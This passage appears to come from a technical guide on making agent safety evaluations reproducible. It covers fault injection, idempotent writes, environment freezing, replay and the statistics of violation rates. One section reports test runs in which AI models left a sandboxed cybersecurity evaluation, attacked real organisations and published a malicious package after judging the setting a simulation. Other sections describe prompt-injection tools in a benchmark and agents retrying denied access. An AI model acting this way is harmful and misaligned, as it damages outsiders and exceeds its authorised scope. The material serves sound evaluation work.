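To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. Of the usable fault reports, 91.3% described permanent faults, 8.0% intermittent ones and 0.75% transient ones. They then tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three scaffolds on 25 tasks, with three attempts at each task. Each combination ran three ways: without the fault-injection program, with the program present but idle, and with the program injecting faults. This gave 1,350 episodes, which they call cells.

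Another model, GPT-4o mini, graded the completed episodes from 0 to 10, and episodes that didn't finish received 0. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 with the idle program to 3.23 with faults.

The program draws a fault at the agent's first tool call. If the fault is permanent, it affects every later call to every tool. In about two thirds of draws, all the tools therefore return error messages for the whole episode. Of the 1,905 faults that occurred, only 9 were transient or intermittent. The score of 3.23 therefore mostly measures what the agents can do without working tools, which depends heavily on the task. The average score fell by 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do from memory, and by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games.

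Permanent errors also led to some risky behaviour. In one task, the agent received "access denied" from all three of its tools and kept repeating the calls with slightly different parameters. In another, an agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the agents never distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. The repeated calls only wasted time here, but trying variations of a denied request against a real access control could itself break a safety rule.

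Wrong results did less than errors to stop the agents from calling faulty tools. When the program permanently corrupted the tools' output by replacing about a third of the words, the agents made an average of 7.5 faulty calls per episode, compared with 4.2 when the tools returned permanent errors. A single wrong price would be much harder to spot than this kind of corruption.

The grading could also reward the wrong response to a broken tool. In one episode with faults, an agent said that it couldn't search for nearby places and offered to try another approach, and it scored 0 on every measure. Another agent answered a unit-conversion task from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.3 for task completion. A user would rather hear that a tool is down than receive an invented figure, so a safety evaluator should score honesty about failures separately from task completion.

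### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is probably that the faults differ in how long they last. If a tool fails independently on 20% of calls, three attempts in a row all fail only 0.8% of the time, whereas they always fail if the tool has failed permanently.

Gupta's results support this explanation. He tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with faults on roughly 15% to 20% of calls. Both models are much older than the leading ones in the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. When the only faults were timeouts, rate limits or partial replies, which a retry can fix, the agents still completed 94% to 99% of tasks, so recovering from short-lived faults evidently doesn't require a recent model.

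Gupta also concludes that rate limits do the most damage, because the success rate was 93.75% with rate limits and 98.75% with timeouts. Each figure comes from 80 episodes, so the gap is four episodes. If the two faults were equally harmful, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in five.

The choice of models may still explain part of the disagreement. Iannillo and colleagues found no detectable difference between the 20B and 120B models in how much of their fault-free score they kept. But the uncertainty was large, both models come from the same family, and a bigger model has little chance to recover better when every tool is broken. Even then, a leading model might recognise and report a permanent fault sooner.

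The scaffold seems to matter less than persistence, at least within the MCP study. Scores fell by 4.3 points in LangChain, a widely used agent framework, and by about 0.9 points more in each of the other two scaffolds. The evidence for these extra losses is borderline (p = 0.048 and p = 0.074). The way the scaffolds responded to a failed call varied more:

| Scaffold | Switches to another tool | Calls the same tool again | Stops calling tools and answers |
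|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench's plan-and-execute loop | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

Switching tools helps when one tool is broken and another can do the same job. It rarely helped in this test because a permanent fault affected all the tools. The plan-and-execute loop might do best in a test where only one tool fails.

The scoring methods also differ, because Rabanser and colleagues count each episode as a success or a failure, while the MCP score gives partial credit for quality. This makes the numbers hard to compare, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because an agent without working tools would also fail τ-bench's database check.

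Nobody has yet varied only how long a tool failure lasts. An evaluator could test this by showing the same agent the same error message, either for a single call or for every call after the failure begins. Running both versions with one tool broken and again with all tools broken would separate the effect of the failure's duration from the effect of how many tools fail. A repeatable fault schedule would let the evaluator compare the versions task by task.

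Neither study estimates how an agent would perform with the faults that occur in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues chose their fault rate by hand. Iannillo and colleagues took their mix of faults from bug reports, and they describe it as a stress test because people rarely report a timeout that goes away when they try again. To estimate a violation rate in deployment, an evaluator needs logs from the actual tools showing how often faults occur, how long they last and how many tools fail together.

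### When a write succeeds but its confirmation is lost

In all three studies, a visible error generally replaces the tool call, so if the agent requests a refund and receives a timeout, no refund has been issued and it is safe to try again. In a real system, the refund may have gone through despite the timeout, and trying again could issue a second one.

Suppose Mei's agent calls a tool that refunds 54.04 for the water bottle. The shop's server records the refund, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent receives only a timeout. If it calls the tool again, the shop may pay Mei a second time, for a total of 108.08. The trajectory would show a timeout followed by one successful refund, so a grader would have to check the shop's records to find the duplicate.

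The agent could also assume that the first call worked. But if the connection dropped before the request reached the server, Mei will never get her money, even though the agent told her it was on its way. The agent can't tell whether the request arrived, so the safe response is to look up the order before doing anything else, and to ask a person if no tool can show whether the refund went through.

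The chance of a duplicate is the product of three probabilities: that the confirmation gets lost, that the agent repeats the write without checking, and that the target accepts it twice. If these are 0.5%, 60% and 50%, each write has a 0.15% chance of producing a duplicate. With four writes per episode, about 0.6% of episodes contain one, so 200 ordinary episodes would include about one duplicate.

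An evaluator can measure how the agent responds much more efficiently by causing the fault deliberately. A hundred episodes with a lost confirmation are enough to estimate the agent's 60% rate to within about 10 percentage points. The test should also include episodes in which the request is lost before the write but the agent sees the same timeout message. Otherwise, an agent that always assumes success would get a perfect score.

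The scaffold may repeat a write without the model's involvement. Many scaffolds automatically retry calls that time out, as the injection program in the Princeton study did. If the scaffold retries a refund, Mei can receive two payments after a single decision by the model. Evaluators should therefore check the scaffold's retry settings and log every request it sends, including those that never appear in the model's context.

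### Idempotency and its limits

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Setting Mei's postcode to the same value twice is idempotent, but paying her twice is not. A payment system can prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that the scaffold attaches to each intended action. If a second request arrives with the same label, the system doesn't pay again.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested this and related safeguards in a program that executes an agent's tool calls. The full version records each action before sending it and attaches a key that the target checks. After a failure, it looks up what the target did, a step called reconciliation. Xu compared this version with three simpler ones that lacked these protections. In the tests, Xu deliberately dropped or delayed the target's confirmation after the target had completed the action.

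Each of the simpler versions repeated the action at the target in 66 of 100 trials. The full version never did. The 66% is not an estimate of how often agents duplicate their actions, because it depends entirely on the mix of operations in the test. For each of the two faults, the 50 trials divided as follows:

| Operation | Trials | Repeated by the simpler versions |
|---|---|---|
| Add an alert | 16 | 16 |
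| Create or overwrite a ticket | 17 | 17 |
| Change a case's status, if it still has the expected old status | 17 | 0 |

The third operation is safe to repeat because the old status is gone after the first change. Mei's shop would have similar protection if its software enforced the once-only rule for returns. Overwriting the ticket repeatedly may also be harmless, since its content ends up the same.

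Suppressing duplicates doesn't establish whether the action happened. In 100 trials on Linux with the key but without reconciliation, the target recorded no duplicates, but the program couldn't determine the outcome in any trial. With reconciliation, it determined the outcome in all 100. An agent with idempotent tools can safely repeat a refund request, but if it stops after a timeout, it still needs to find out whether the refund went through before it says anything to Mei.

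Because of its safeguards, the full version completed only about one seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. It also marked an action as finished only if evidence had been saved, so when Xu caused the saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

This is a single-author preprint without peer review. Its evidence is narrower than the number of trials suggests, because Xu used the same 24 constructed cases and 96 saved model responses throughout. Xu added the experiment with lost confirmations later, because the original experiment had not verified that the faults took place.

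No model took part in the trials, which is their most important limit for agent safety. The program resent a saved request unchanged, so the results don't show whether a model would retry, check first or give up. A model that retries may write a new request with a different note or a slightly different amount. If the scaffold treats this as a new action, it will attach a new key, and the target will execute both requests. Evaluators should test the key with the agent's own retries as well as exact copies of a request.

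### How memory limits change what works

Coding agents also depend on the machine where they run their commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an investigation that began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of problems with the machines, most of them unrelated to the model.

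Each task runs in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own share of memory and processing power. The operator sets a guaranteed amount and a hard limit, and the system kills the container if it exceeds the limit. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended value, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an episode. The official leaderboard used a more lenient system.

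Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended values (1x) to no limit. The model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, not significant (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points, but success rose by only about 2 points. Many of the agents whose containers crashed would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no limit, errors fell by 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than half of that rise must have come from other episodes, allowing for some sampling error.

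Anthropic attributes the rest to strategies that extra memory makes possible. In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A memory limit can therefore change which of two AI models scores higher.

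The effect of extra memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 percentage points unless the setups are known to match.

A fixed memory limit is a difference between setups, but the load on a shared machine can change between runs of the same setup. Anthropic's staff noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they didn't measure this. They recommend spreading runs across several days and times of day.

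These experiments measured success rather than violations, but computing limits could affect safety results in the same way. An agent whose installation fails might delete files or stop other processes to free memory, possibly without permission. A crash, like a blocked website, can also end an episode before the agent reaches a dangerous step. Lowering the crash rate makes it matter less whether crashed episodes are excluded.

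### Setting the limits, and Terminal-Bench 4.0

Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher hard limit for each task. The gap between them should be large enough to absorb brief spikes in memory use but small enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended value met this condition.

A small test can meet this condition just because it is noisy. A rise of about 2 points with p = 0.40 implies a standard error of a little over 2 points, so the true effect of moving from 1x to 3x could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 6, as large as the whole effect of removing the limit. It would be safer to choose an acceptable difference in advance, such as 2 points, and run enough episodes to show that the true difference is smaller.

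Terminal-Bench 4.0 applied Anthropic's method by running its tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing settings that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has the same 8-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors occur because the model refuses the task or exceeds its output limit.

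Even a generous time limit affects some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time, and its execution times varied widely. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so evaluators can't attribute a change in score between versions 3.0 and 4.0 to the new limits or a better agent alone. Evaluators can now tell from the version number how to handle old results. If the first number changes, for example after the maintainers adjust resources, evaluators must rerun the agents. If the second changes, they need only regrade the existing trajectories, and if the third changes, they can reuse the old scores.

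Removing the effect of limits makes sense for a benchmark that measures what a model can do. A safety test should instead use the memory, time limits and retry settings that the agent will have in deployment, because these settings help determine which strategies the agent tries and what it does when one fails. If the deployment settings are unknown, the evaluator can run the test under tight and generous limits and report the violation rate for each.

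## Freezing, replaying or varying the environment

Evaluators control much of the chance that an agent meets. They can give every episode the same pages, clock and tool faults, play back responses from an earlier episode, or draw new conditions each time. The best choice depends on what they want to learn:

| Aim | Suitable environment | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two models | Frozen, or varied identically for both | The ranking may hold only under the conditions tested |
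| Find the cause of one failure | Replayed or restored to a chosen moment, then continued many times | The restored state may differ from the original |
| Predict behaviour in use | Varied as much as in deployment | The test costs more and may affect outsiders |

Suppose two models handle Mei's return, and only one of them hits a timeout. If that model breaks a rule, the timeout may be the cause, so a fair comparison gives the timeout to both models or to neither. An evaluator who wants to know why an agent skipped Mei's confirmation needs the exact conversation that led up to that point, but that one conversation is poor evidence of how the agent treats the shop's other customers.

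### Snapshots, clocks and seeds

*Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering agents after crashes, divides an environment's state into files, running processes and external systems. Files and databases are the easiest to freeze. To freeze them, the evaluator pauses the agent between steps, copies the disk and the database, and saves the agent's context from the same moment. The coding system in *SPROUT* (2026) does this after every turn. Each restored copy writes its changes to a separate layer, so continuations can't affect one another. Each new snapshot stores only what has changed.

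Snapshots of this kind are quick to save and restore. In *RippleCP* (2026), another study of coding agents, saving one took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.7, so an evaluator could restore twenty copies in about three minutes. But these snapshots leave out running processes, so a server the agent had started would be gone after the restore. SPROUT avoids this problem by forbidding background processes.

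A snapshot for a web agent needs to include the browser's memory, because a half-filled form may exist only there. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses two programs, Podman and CRIU, to save a container's files together with its running processes and browser memory. Restoring the container closes its open network connections. According to the paper, its checks can't prove that the restored state is completely equivalent to the original, or that the episode would continue identically if outside services are involved.

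Restoring a snapshot cannot undo changes outside it, such as an email the agent has sent. *Planarian* (2026) records a compensating action for each change to a remote service and runs it when the agent returns to an earlier state. For a hotel booking, that action might be a cancellation. The hotel may still charge a fee or sell the room to someone else, so a test copy of the service is safer where one exists.

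The evaluator controls the clock by making the database, browser and tools all read the same artificial time. The clock should usually start at the same moment in every episode and then advance, for example by 50 seconds per step, so that approvals can still expire.

The evaluator creates the world's contents from a *seed*, a number that starts a pseudo-random generator. The same seed always produces the same customers, prices and stock. Using separate seeds for separate parts of the world helps prevent an added customer from changing every price generated after it.

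### Ten websites with one fixed world per task

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun et al., 2026) combines these techniques in WebStep, a benchmark with 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites, including a shop, a mail program and a calendar. Each task has its own seed, which determines all the data on the site, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Each task's version of the site contains exactly one correct item. Many also contain items that look right in the search results but have, for example, the wrong seller on their detail page.

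Because the sites record states such as "opened this product", the researchers could compare a successful and a failed trajectory on the same task and find the last state they shared, which they call the *bifurcation point*. When the failed agent took a wrong step there, it most often opened the wrong item, which accounted for 33% to 79% of such errors, depending on the agent.

A bifurcation point is a good place to look for the cause of a failure, but finding one doesn't establish the cause. Two agents on the same product page may have read different pages on the way there, and the failed agent might have recovered from its first wrong action.

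Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed worlds don't remove randomness in the model, but they report low variance across repeated runs of the two hosted agents.

They count an episode as a success if the agent finds the right item and gathers enough information but never takes the final action, such as placing the order. This scoring rule would be unsuitable for safety tests because the final action is often the one that could break a safety rule.

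### Playing back recorded responses

An evaluator can record a tool's responses instead of rebuilding the tool. During a live episode, the scaffold logs each call with its arguments and the response. In a later episode, it looks up each call in the log and returns the saved response without contacting the tool. The log must also number repeated calls, since the second request for a chair's stock level may have returned a different number from the first.

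*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) connects three existing benchmarks and replays each in a different way. The suite restores a snapshot of the repository for coding tasks, replays a recorded trace of events with a fixed version of the grader for the web tasks of WebArena Verified, and reproduces only summary statistics for very short browser tasks.

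On WebArena Verified, live execution took 7,038 milliseconds on average, while replay took 6.45 milliseconds, roughly a thousandth of the time, presumably because it reads stored events instead of operating a browser. Replay is useful for regrading old trajectories, but a new agent still needs time to generate its own actions.

Zhong and colleagues also attach a *freeze record* to every reported run. It lists the versions of the task, model, prompt template, environment, grader and replay software, along with the rule for choosing seeds. If a replay gives a different result, the evaluator can use the record to check whether any of these has changed.

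### When the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording

Suppose the recorded agent looked up Mei by name and postcode, and a new agent tries to look her up by email address. The log has no response to this call. Even if only 5% of calls are missing from the log, there is only a 20% chance that it covers every call in an episode of 31 calls (the average for the coding agents discussed earlier). A different model will probably make more unrecorded calls than the model that produced the log, so plain replay is a poor way to compare models.

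The evaluator then has three options:

| Response to a missing call | Where it works | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the episode | Finding where a new agent first departs from an old one | It discards what the agent would have done next |
| Send the call to the live tool | Read-only calls, or a test copy of the service | It mixes old and new data, and a write can affect real people |
| Let a model invent the response | Exploring cheaply what the agent might try | The response may contradict earlier ones or grant a permission that the real tool would refuse |

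Stopping loses less information if the evaluator grades the call that caused the stop. If the agent tries to issue a refund without Mei's confirmation, the attempt breaks the rule regardless of what the tool would have returned. An evaluator who drops stopped episodes also drops many of the new violations. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, marks an outcome as unverified if it depends on a point where the replay diverged, such as a command that needs the network.

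A live response can contradict the recorded ones. For example, the recorded catalogue may list a chair that the shop has since sold, so the agent's order fails for a reason no real customer would encounter.

Invented responses are common in robotics, where real attempts are slow. *Rollback* (2026) uses a learned model of the physical world to predict what would happen if a robot acted differently from some point in a real attempt. In one case, 9 of 12 predicted continuations pulled a block out of a tower without knocking the tower over. A robot would have to reproduce these predicted successes before anyone relied on them. For an office agent, the risk is that the model generates an approval that nobody gave, so that a violation counts as permitted behaviour.

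A simulated tool that calculates its response from the current state works better than a recording, if the evaluator has the resources to build one. τ-bench's Python tools can look up a user by email as easily as by name, so the agent isn't limited to calls that were recorded in advance. Recordings are most useful for material the agent only reads, such as an archived news page.

### Branching from a saved moment

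A *branch point* is a saved moment from which the evaluator runs several continuations. Let q_t be the chance that the episode ends in a violation, given everything up to step t. Comparing q_t before and after an event shows how much the event changed the risk.

The evaluator estimates q_t in four steps:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's context from the same moment.
2. Check the restoration before the model acts. SecondChance compares tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) with the saved originals.
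3. Let the agent continue to the end, with a simulated user who writes new replies instead of repeating the old ones.
4. Repeat from a fresh restoration and count the violations.

*RESCUE* (2026), a study of robots, uses a stricter check. With random disturbances switched off, a restored episode must reproduce the rest of the original. An agent on a hosted model can't meet this standard because its output may vary, but the evaluator can restore the episode, repeat the original tool calls and check that the tools return the same responses.

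RESCUE begins with four continuations per branch point and increases the number to 16 where the result is close to its threshold. Four are enough for rough screening at best, because if the true chance of success is 50%, all four have the same outcome one time in eight.

Some agent studies run only one continuation per option. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) saved 1,036 decision points and tried each permitted type of action once at each one, recording whether the episode succeeded and whether the agent made a critical error. If two actions each succeed half the time, a single trial of each will make one look better in half of all comparisons. This noise partly averages out over the thousands of records used as training data, but the result at any one decision point is weak evidence of which action is better.

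*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives an example from coding. At turn 3 of one episode, the agent read the test file, found the tolerance it needed and later passed the hidden tests. In a continuation from the same point, it read the documentation instead and failed. The paper gives turn 3 full credit for training, but warns that one pair of continuations doesn't prove that the choice caused the difference.

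### Twenty continuations from each of two branch points

Suppose an agent issued Mei's return at step 12 without asking for her confirmation. The evaluator has snapshots from step 4, when the agent had just found her order, and from step 9, when Mei had just written "do whatever is cheapest". Twenty new continuations from each give these invented results:

| Branch point | Violations | Estimated risk | 95% interval |
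|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Step 9 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |

The risk rose by 55 percentage points between the two steps, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 73 points. This is good evidence that something between them made the violation much more likely. The agent still behaved safely in 6 of the 20 continuations from step 9, so the outcome wasn't settled at that point.

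The original episode ended in a violation, so its risk eventually reached 100%. Of the 85-point rise after step 4, about 55 points came before step 9 and 30 after it. These shares always add up to the total rise because each one begins where the previous one ended.

Mei's message is the most likely cause, but the agent also took several steps between the two snapshots. The evaluator can isolate the message's effect by branching immediately before and after it. The evaluator can also restore step 8, have Mei write "tell me both amounts first" in half of the continuations, and compare the violation rates between the two halves.

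The original episode should not count as a twenty-first continuation from either point, because the evaluator chose it for its violation. An evaluator who searches many steps for the biggest rise should confirm that rise with new continuations from the same two points.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to search agents by deleting one document from a list of results and continuing from there. It attributes every later difference in the agent's behavior to the missing document. That is too strong if the agent's output can vary even with the same documents, in which case the evaluator needs several continuations with the document and several without it. RippleCP couldn't control its agents' sampling either, and it warns that the difference between two matched continuations can change sign. It repeats unstable comparisons and keeps every result.

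### Giving both models the same environment draws

An evaluator can vary the environment and still compare two models fairly by giving both the same variations. Simulation researchers call this method *common random numbers*. For example, if the inventory tool times out for model A in the seventh episode, it also times out for model B in that episode.

Let A and B be the two models' outcomes, with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and let μ_A and μ_B be their averages. The variance of the difference is

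Var(A − B) = E[((A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B))²]

Multiplying out the square gives (A − μ_A)² + (B − μ_B)² − 2(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B). The averages of these three terms are the two variances and the covariance, so

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if the conditions that lead one model into a violation also tend to lead the other into one. With separate draws, it is zero.

Suppose an evaluator draws 500 versions of the environment for one task. Model A breaks a rule in 10% of them and model B in 6%. The variances are 0.09 for A and 0.0564 for B. If both models break it in the same 4% of versions, the covariance is 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.06, or 0.034.

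| | Separate draws | Same draws |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference | 0.146 | 0.078 |
| Standard error with 500 episodes per model | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Size of the 4-point gap in standard errors | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The evaluator would need about 930 episodes per model to get the same precision from separate draws. Pairing provides this gain only if the analysis subtracts the outcomes pair by pair. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that pairing helps when the outcomes for the same seed are positively correlated and makes no difference when they are unrelated. By the formula above, a negative correlation would make pairing worse than separate draws, for instance if a faster server helped one model and hurt the other.

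Common random numbers are useful for comparisons, but they make an average less precise. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, gives the effective number of independent episodes when n episodes share one environment draw:

n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

λ is the share of the variance that comes from the environment. If λ is 30%, eight episodes under one draw are worth only about 2.6 independent ones for estimating the agent's average. To estimate a violation rate in use, an evaluator should therefore spread the episodes over many draws.

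### Why the benefit shrinks after trajectories part

Sharing a random draw between two models only helps while they are doing the same thing. If model A searches for a chair while model B writes to Mei, a timeout in the search tool affects only A.

A simple model shows what this does in long episodes. Suppose the environment draw at each of n steps moves an agent's score up or down with variance v. At each step, two agents that are still on the same path have a chance d of parting, and after that their draws are unrelated. Ignoring randomness in the models themselves, each agent's score has a variance of nv. The covariance adds up only the steps before they part:

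Cov(A, B) = v · [(1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)ⁿ] = v · (1 − d) · [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ] / d

With a 5% chance of parting per step, the covariance can never exceed 19v, while the variances keep growing:

| Steps | Variance of each score | Covariance | Share of environment variance that pairing removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10v | 7.6v | 76% |
| 30 | 30v | 14.9v | 50% |
| 100 | 100v | 18.9v | 19% |

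Randomness in the models reduces the benefit further, because it adds to both variances and not to the covariance.

The evaluator can preserve some of the benefit by linking each draw to an event instead of a position in the episode. If the twelfth tool call fails in every episode, that call may be a refund for one agent and a harmless search for another. Sakib's simulator identifies each event by the tool, the item it concerns and how often the agent has already made that request, so the first stock check on Mei's chair gets the same draw whether it comes third or twelfth. Rewording a free-text argument doesn't change the draw. The same draw can still have different consequences, since a rate limit depends on what else the agent has called recently.

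Matching fault schedules can easily go wrong, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) shows. The paper compares five ways of recovering from tool faults on 100 synthetic tasks, with six fault rates and three seeds, and describes the fault schedules as matched. Its self-healing program, which diagnoses a fault before choosing a remedy, completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for simple retries.

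But they also list the recovery method as an input to the seed for each fault. If the program works as they describe, two methods face the same fault rate but different faults, so the design probably lost the extra precision of common random numbers. The result still holds, because each method had 1,800 episodes, and a gap of 4.3 points is about seven standard errors even without matching. An evaluator can check for this seeding mistake by printing and comparing the fault schedules for two methods before running any agents.

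### Six test runs that reached the real internet

A sealed test environment also protects outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open.

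Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to a break-in. Four of them involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target, so it attacked the real company instead and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour before it was removed. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

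The rate of six in 141,006 doesn't give the chance that an agent with internet access will attack a stranger, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the reviewed runs had an open connection, and four of the six came from one scenario.

The incidents are a strong argument for running dangerous tests in a frozen environment and for checking from inside it that outside connections are blocked, since a sentence in the prompt doesn't block them. Before the first episode, the evaluator can try to reach an outside address from every machine the agent may use, and keep monitoring the network during the test. Anthropic says that validating the access paths and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

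Sealing an environment also has a drawback, because an agent may behave differently if it concludes that the environment is fake. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 first recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks correctly showed the year as 2026. If a correct date can lead a model to that conclusion, a clock frozen in the past might do so more often, so the violation rate in the frozen test might not carry over to real use. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

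### What one frozen world can hide

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found a case where freezing produced perfectly repeatable results that depended on an irrelevant detail. In Agent Security Bench, each agent has two ordinary tools and one attacker's tool, whose description contains a malicious instruction. The benchmark's code passes the tools through a Python set, and a number called the hash seed affects their order.

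With a fixed hash seed, repeated runs gave identical results for all seven agents. With a new seed, up to 17% of an agent's results changed because the attacker's tool had moved to another place in the tool list. The overall attack success rate changed by at most 5 points, since the individual changes mostly cancelled out. Sorting the tools alphabetically wouldn't solve the problem, because the benchmark's naming convention puts the attacker's tools first, which raised the attack success rate by up to 19 points compared with the reverse order.

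The hidden seed can also change how effective a defence appears. One prompt-based defence reduced successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points under one seed and by 1.8 under another. An evaluator who froze the first seed could measure 4.5 points in every repeat and miss this variation.

Bounite and Iklassov propose a strict test. The evaluator reruns the agent with and without the defence under a second seed, adds the shares of results that changed in each version, and accepts the defence's effect only if it exceeds this sum under both seeds. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the seed once altered 59 of 400 results, or about 15%. If the defended version were equally sensitive, the defence would need an effect of almost 30 percentage points. The test protects against a seed chosen to make the defence look good, but it would miss most useful improvements.

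Averaging over several tool orders is much more sensitive than a standard test on single runs. With six random orders for each version of the agent, the researchers detected an artificial 3-point effect in all 2,000 of their trials, compared with 29.5% for the standard test.

Zhong and colleagues found that conditions can also reverse a ranking, so the option that scores best in a clean test may be the wrong one for a busy system. They compared two programs for managing test runs. The first discards invalid samples, and the second changes how many episodes run at once when the grader has a backlog. The first scored higher in clean conditions (0.052 against 0.045 on a measure of reward over time) and lower under moderate load (0.035 against 0.045). The order reversed in all 12 combinations of serving software, seed and budget. These programs are not AI models, and all 12 combinations use the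 same web benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how often model rankings would reverse.

Evaluators can keep most of the benefits of freezing without relying on one world. They can generate, say, 50 worlds from 50 seeds, with different customers, tool orders and fault schedules, and run both models in all of them. They can still reproduce each episode's environment for debugging, and they can see how much the result depends on the choice of world. They should fix the seeds before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the favourable ones.

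Changing the seed varies only what the designer built into the environment. Chung and colleagues' sites have no changing content, personalised recommendations or slow-loading pages, so running fifty more seeds would not test how an agent handles them. Yuan and colleagues' generated sites include pop-ups and delays, so they can test some of these conditions safely. For the rest, the evaluator needs a smaller set of episodes on real services, with test accounts and a hard block on any action that could reach another person.

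## Why safety results on multi-step tasks vary more than single-turn scores

When an evaluator runs the same agent twice through the same 50 scenarios, the violation rates often differ by several percentage points. When a model answers 1,000 harmful prompts once each, the share of unsafe answers may change by only half a point between runs. Multi-step tests usually vary more because they have fewer tasks and often higher violation rates. Episode length alone doesn't make a yes-or-no result more variable. Diverging trajectories add variation only when they make a scenario's outcome less certain.

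### Length and variance

If an episode is scored 1 when the agent breaks the rule and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of the score is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a violation. This formula holds for any number of steps. The variance is zero if the agent always or never breaks the rule, and it peaks at 0.25 if the agent breaks it half the time.

Longer episodes can change p, though. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking the rule at each turn. The variance is 0.05 over one turn. Over 14 turns, the chance of at least one violation is 51% and the variance reaches 0.25. Over 60 turns, the chance is 95% and the variance falls back to 0.04. A very long test can give a steadier violation rate than one of medium length because the agent nearly always fails it.

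If a run has one independent episode in each of N fixed scenarios, and scenario i has a violation chance of pᵢ, then

Var(violation rate) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

The square root of this is the run-to-run standard deviation. It depends on how the violations are distributed, as four ways of averaging 25% over 50 scenarios show:

| Scenarios | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|
| All 50 have a 25% chance of a violation | 6.1 points |
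| 25 have a 50% chance, 25 have none | 5.0 points |
| 10 always fail, 5 have a 50% chance, 35 never fail | 2.2 points |
| A quarter always fail, the rest never do | 0 |

(A quarter of 50 is 12 or 13 scenarios in practice.)

The formula can also be written as

Var(violation rate) = [p̄(1 − p̄) − V] / N

Here p̄ is the average violation rate and V is the variance of the pᵢ across scenarios. The two forms are equal because the average of pᵢ² is p̄² + V. For a given average rate and number of scenarios, divergence increases the run-to-run variance only if it reduces V. Divergence reduces V when scenarios that the agent always passed or always failed become ones that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

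### What the environment adds

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, define multi-turn problems in a way that shows where the extra uncertainty enters. Each step has two random draws:

aₜ ~ P_agent(· | cₜ₋₁)

oₜ ~ P_env(· | cₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The agent draws its action aₜ given the context so far, cₜ₋₁, and the environment then draws its response oₜ.

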